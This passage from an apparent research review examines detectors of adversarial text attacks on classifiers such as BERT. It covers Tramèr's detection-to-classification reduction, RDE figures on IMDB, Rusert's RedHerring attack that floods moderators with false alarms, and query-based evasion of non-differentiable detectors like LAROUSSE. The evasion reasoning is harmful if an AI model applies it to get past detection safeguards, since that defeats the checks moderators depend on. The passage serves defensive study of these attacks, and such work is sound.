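These results can't be carried over directly to text. An image attack can adjust thousands of pixels slightly to fool both the classifier and the detector, while a text attack must choose from a limited set of words. That may partly explain why RDE lost only a few points on IMDB. But Yoo and colleagues' main test was also much milder than the image tests, because the attack was not designed to lower RDE's score.

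### From robust detection to robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to doubt very strong claims about detection. He treats the classifier and detector as one system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust up to a distance ε on a clean input x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version of x within ε.

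Given such a system, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything and is correct for every altered version x̂ within ε/2 of x:

1. If the system accepts x̂, output its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and output the label of that one.

The search always succeeds, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x. Any other accepted input x′ that it finds also has the right label, because

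d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

and the system labels correctly everything it accepts within ε of x. Robust detection at a distance ε therefore implies robust classification at ε/2. The argument resembles a result about error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

For text, the distance could be the number of words that differ. A system that handles every change of up to four words would then give a classifier that handles every change of up to two. For a ten-word text with 50 candidates per word, the search covers 113,001 versions, which is slow but possible. For a median-length IMDB review with a limit of 16 changed words, it covers about 4 × 10²⁶ versions.

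This computing time is the main limit of the result, because a fast, robust detector could exist even if every equally robust classifier is too slow to use. Tramèr doubts that this gap explains the published results, because the new classifier needs no extra training data, and current evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computing power.

The proof also has premises that text detectors rarely meet. It requires a guarantee against every alteration within ε, so a high detection rate on a few attacks isn't enough. It also uses the triangle inequality, so the distance must be a metric. Synonym constraints don't provide one. For example, "tremendous" may be an acceptable replacement for "wonderful", and "huge" for "tremendous", but "huge" is not an acceptable replacement for "wonderful". Tramèr notes a similar exception for attacks that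 cover part of an image with a patch, because patch size isn't a metric.

Counting changed words gives a metric, but it allows "dreadful" to replace "wonderful". To be robust on a clean positive review, the system would then have to accept it and reject or mislabel a genuine negative review that differs by one word, so no system can be robust on both.

Despite these limits, the reduction is useful for checking whether a claim is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 image detectors, reading their results as if they held for every attack. For 12 of them, the claims implied classifiers far more robust than any known. They included two methods on which text detectors have drawn:

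- Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector implied a classifier with at least 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the best known classifier had 59% at the same distance.
- Ma and colleagues' LID detector implied at least 99% on MNIST, compared with 72%.

Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks.

RDE's results for text can be read the same way. For BERT on IMDB, RDE has a 10% false positive rate and misses 3.4% of TextFooler attacks, and the classifier gets 8.1% of clean reviews wrong. Even if these errors never overlap, the combined system is right in about 78% of cases. Nguyen and Luu's defence, which has to label every text, reached 44.2% under TextFooler. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different limits and the reduction halves the distance, but RDE's 78% is unlikely to hold against every permitted change.

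### Recent tests and deliberate false alarms

Newer work on text still commonly uses fixed attacks. Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the classifier, and their description of the attacker doesn't mention access to RTD-Guard. Tuck and Verma tested GPS on texts from three standard attacks that targeted only the classifiers. There may be few adaptive tests of text detectors from 2025 and 2026.

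In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) altered texts so that the detector raised an alarm while the classifier still gave the right label. The aim is to waste moderators' time until they stop trusting the detector. The attacker can query both the classifier and the detector. Rusert tested the attack against WDR, FGWS and UAPAD on four datasets, but not against any density-based detector.

Before the attack, the detectors correctly left most of the texts unflagged. The attack reduced that share by an average of 39 percentage points for WDR and UAPAD and 62 for FGWS. For RoBERTa on IMDB, FGWS left 92.1% of the original reviews unflagged but only 21.6% of the altered ones. The classifiers' accuracy stayed the same or rose.

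As with failed attacks, whether these alarms count as false depends on the detector's purpose. A moderation team that needs to find misclassified posts would waste time on these alarms.

Rusert also proposes a defence that checks the classifier's confidence, which restored detection accuracy to as much as 80%. If such a check dismisses alarms about texts classified with high confidence, it would also dismiss alarms about attacks that continue past the decision boundary, so protecting against one adaptive attack would weaken the detector against another.

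### Whether a non-differentiable score protects the detector

Colombo and colleagues argue that LAROUSSE is robust to gradient-based attacks because its halfspace-mass depth isn't differentiable. A tiny movement of the embedding usually crosses none of the random halfspace boundaries, so the score stays the same and its gradient is zero. The exact gradient therefore gives an attack no direction to follow.

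Most word substitution attacks don't need gradients. TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE compare the classifier's outputs for different candidate words, and an attacker could compare detector scores in the same way. A word swap moves the embedding much further than the tiny step used to define a gradient, and can cross many of LAROUSSE's 10,000 boundaries at once. The attacks in Colombo and colleagues' benchmark averaged about 800 tries per text, so long searches are already normal.

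Rusert's experiment supports this objection. The version of WDR attacked there uses decision trees, which aren't differentiable either, and queries alone changed its decision on many texts. The attack raised the suspicion score instead of lowering it, so it doesn't directly test evasion. Colombo and colleagues' main experiments don't include an attack that targets LAROUSSE.

Hiding the detector's score and limiting queries would hinder this kind of search more directly than removing the gradient would. Neither measure would stop the adaptive attack that Yoo and colleagues tested on RDE, because it uses only the classifier's confidence and never queries the detector.
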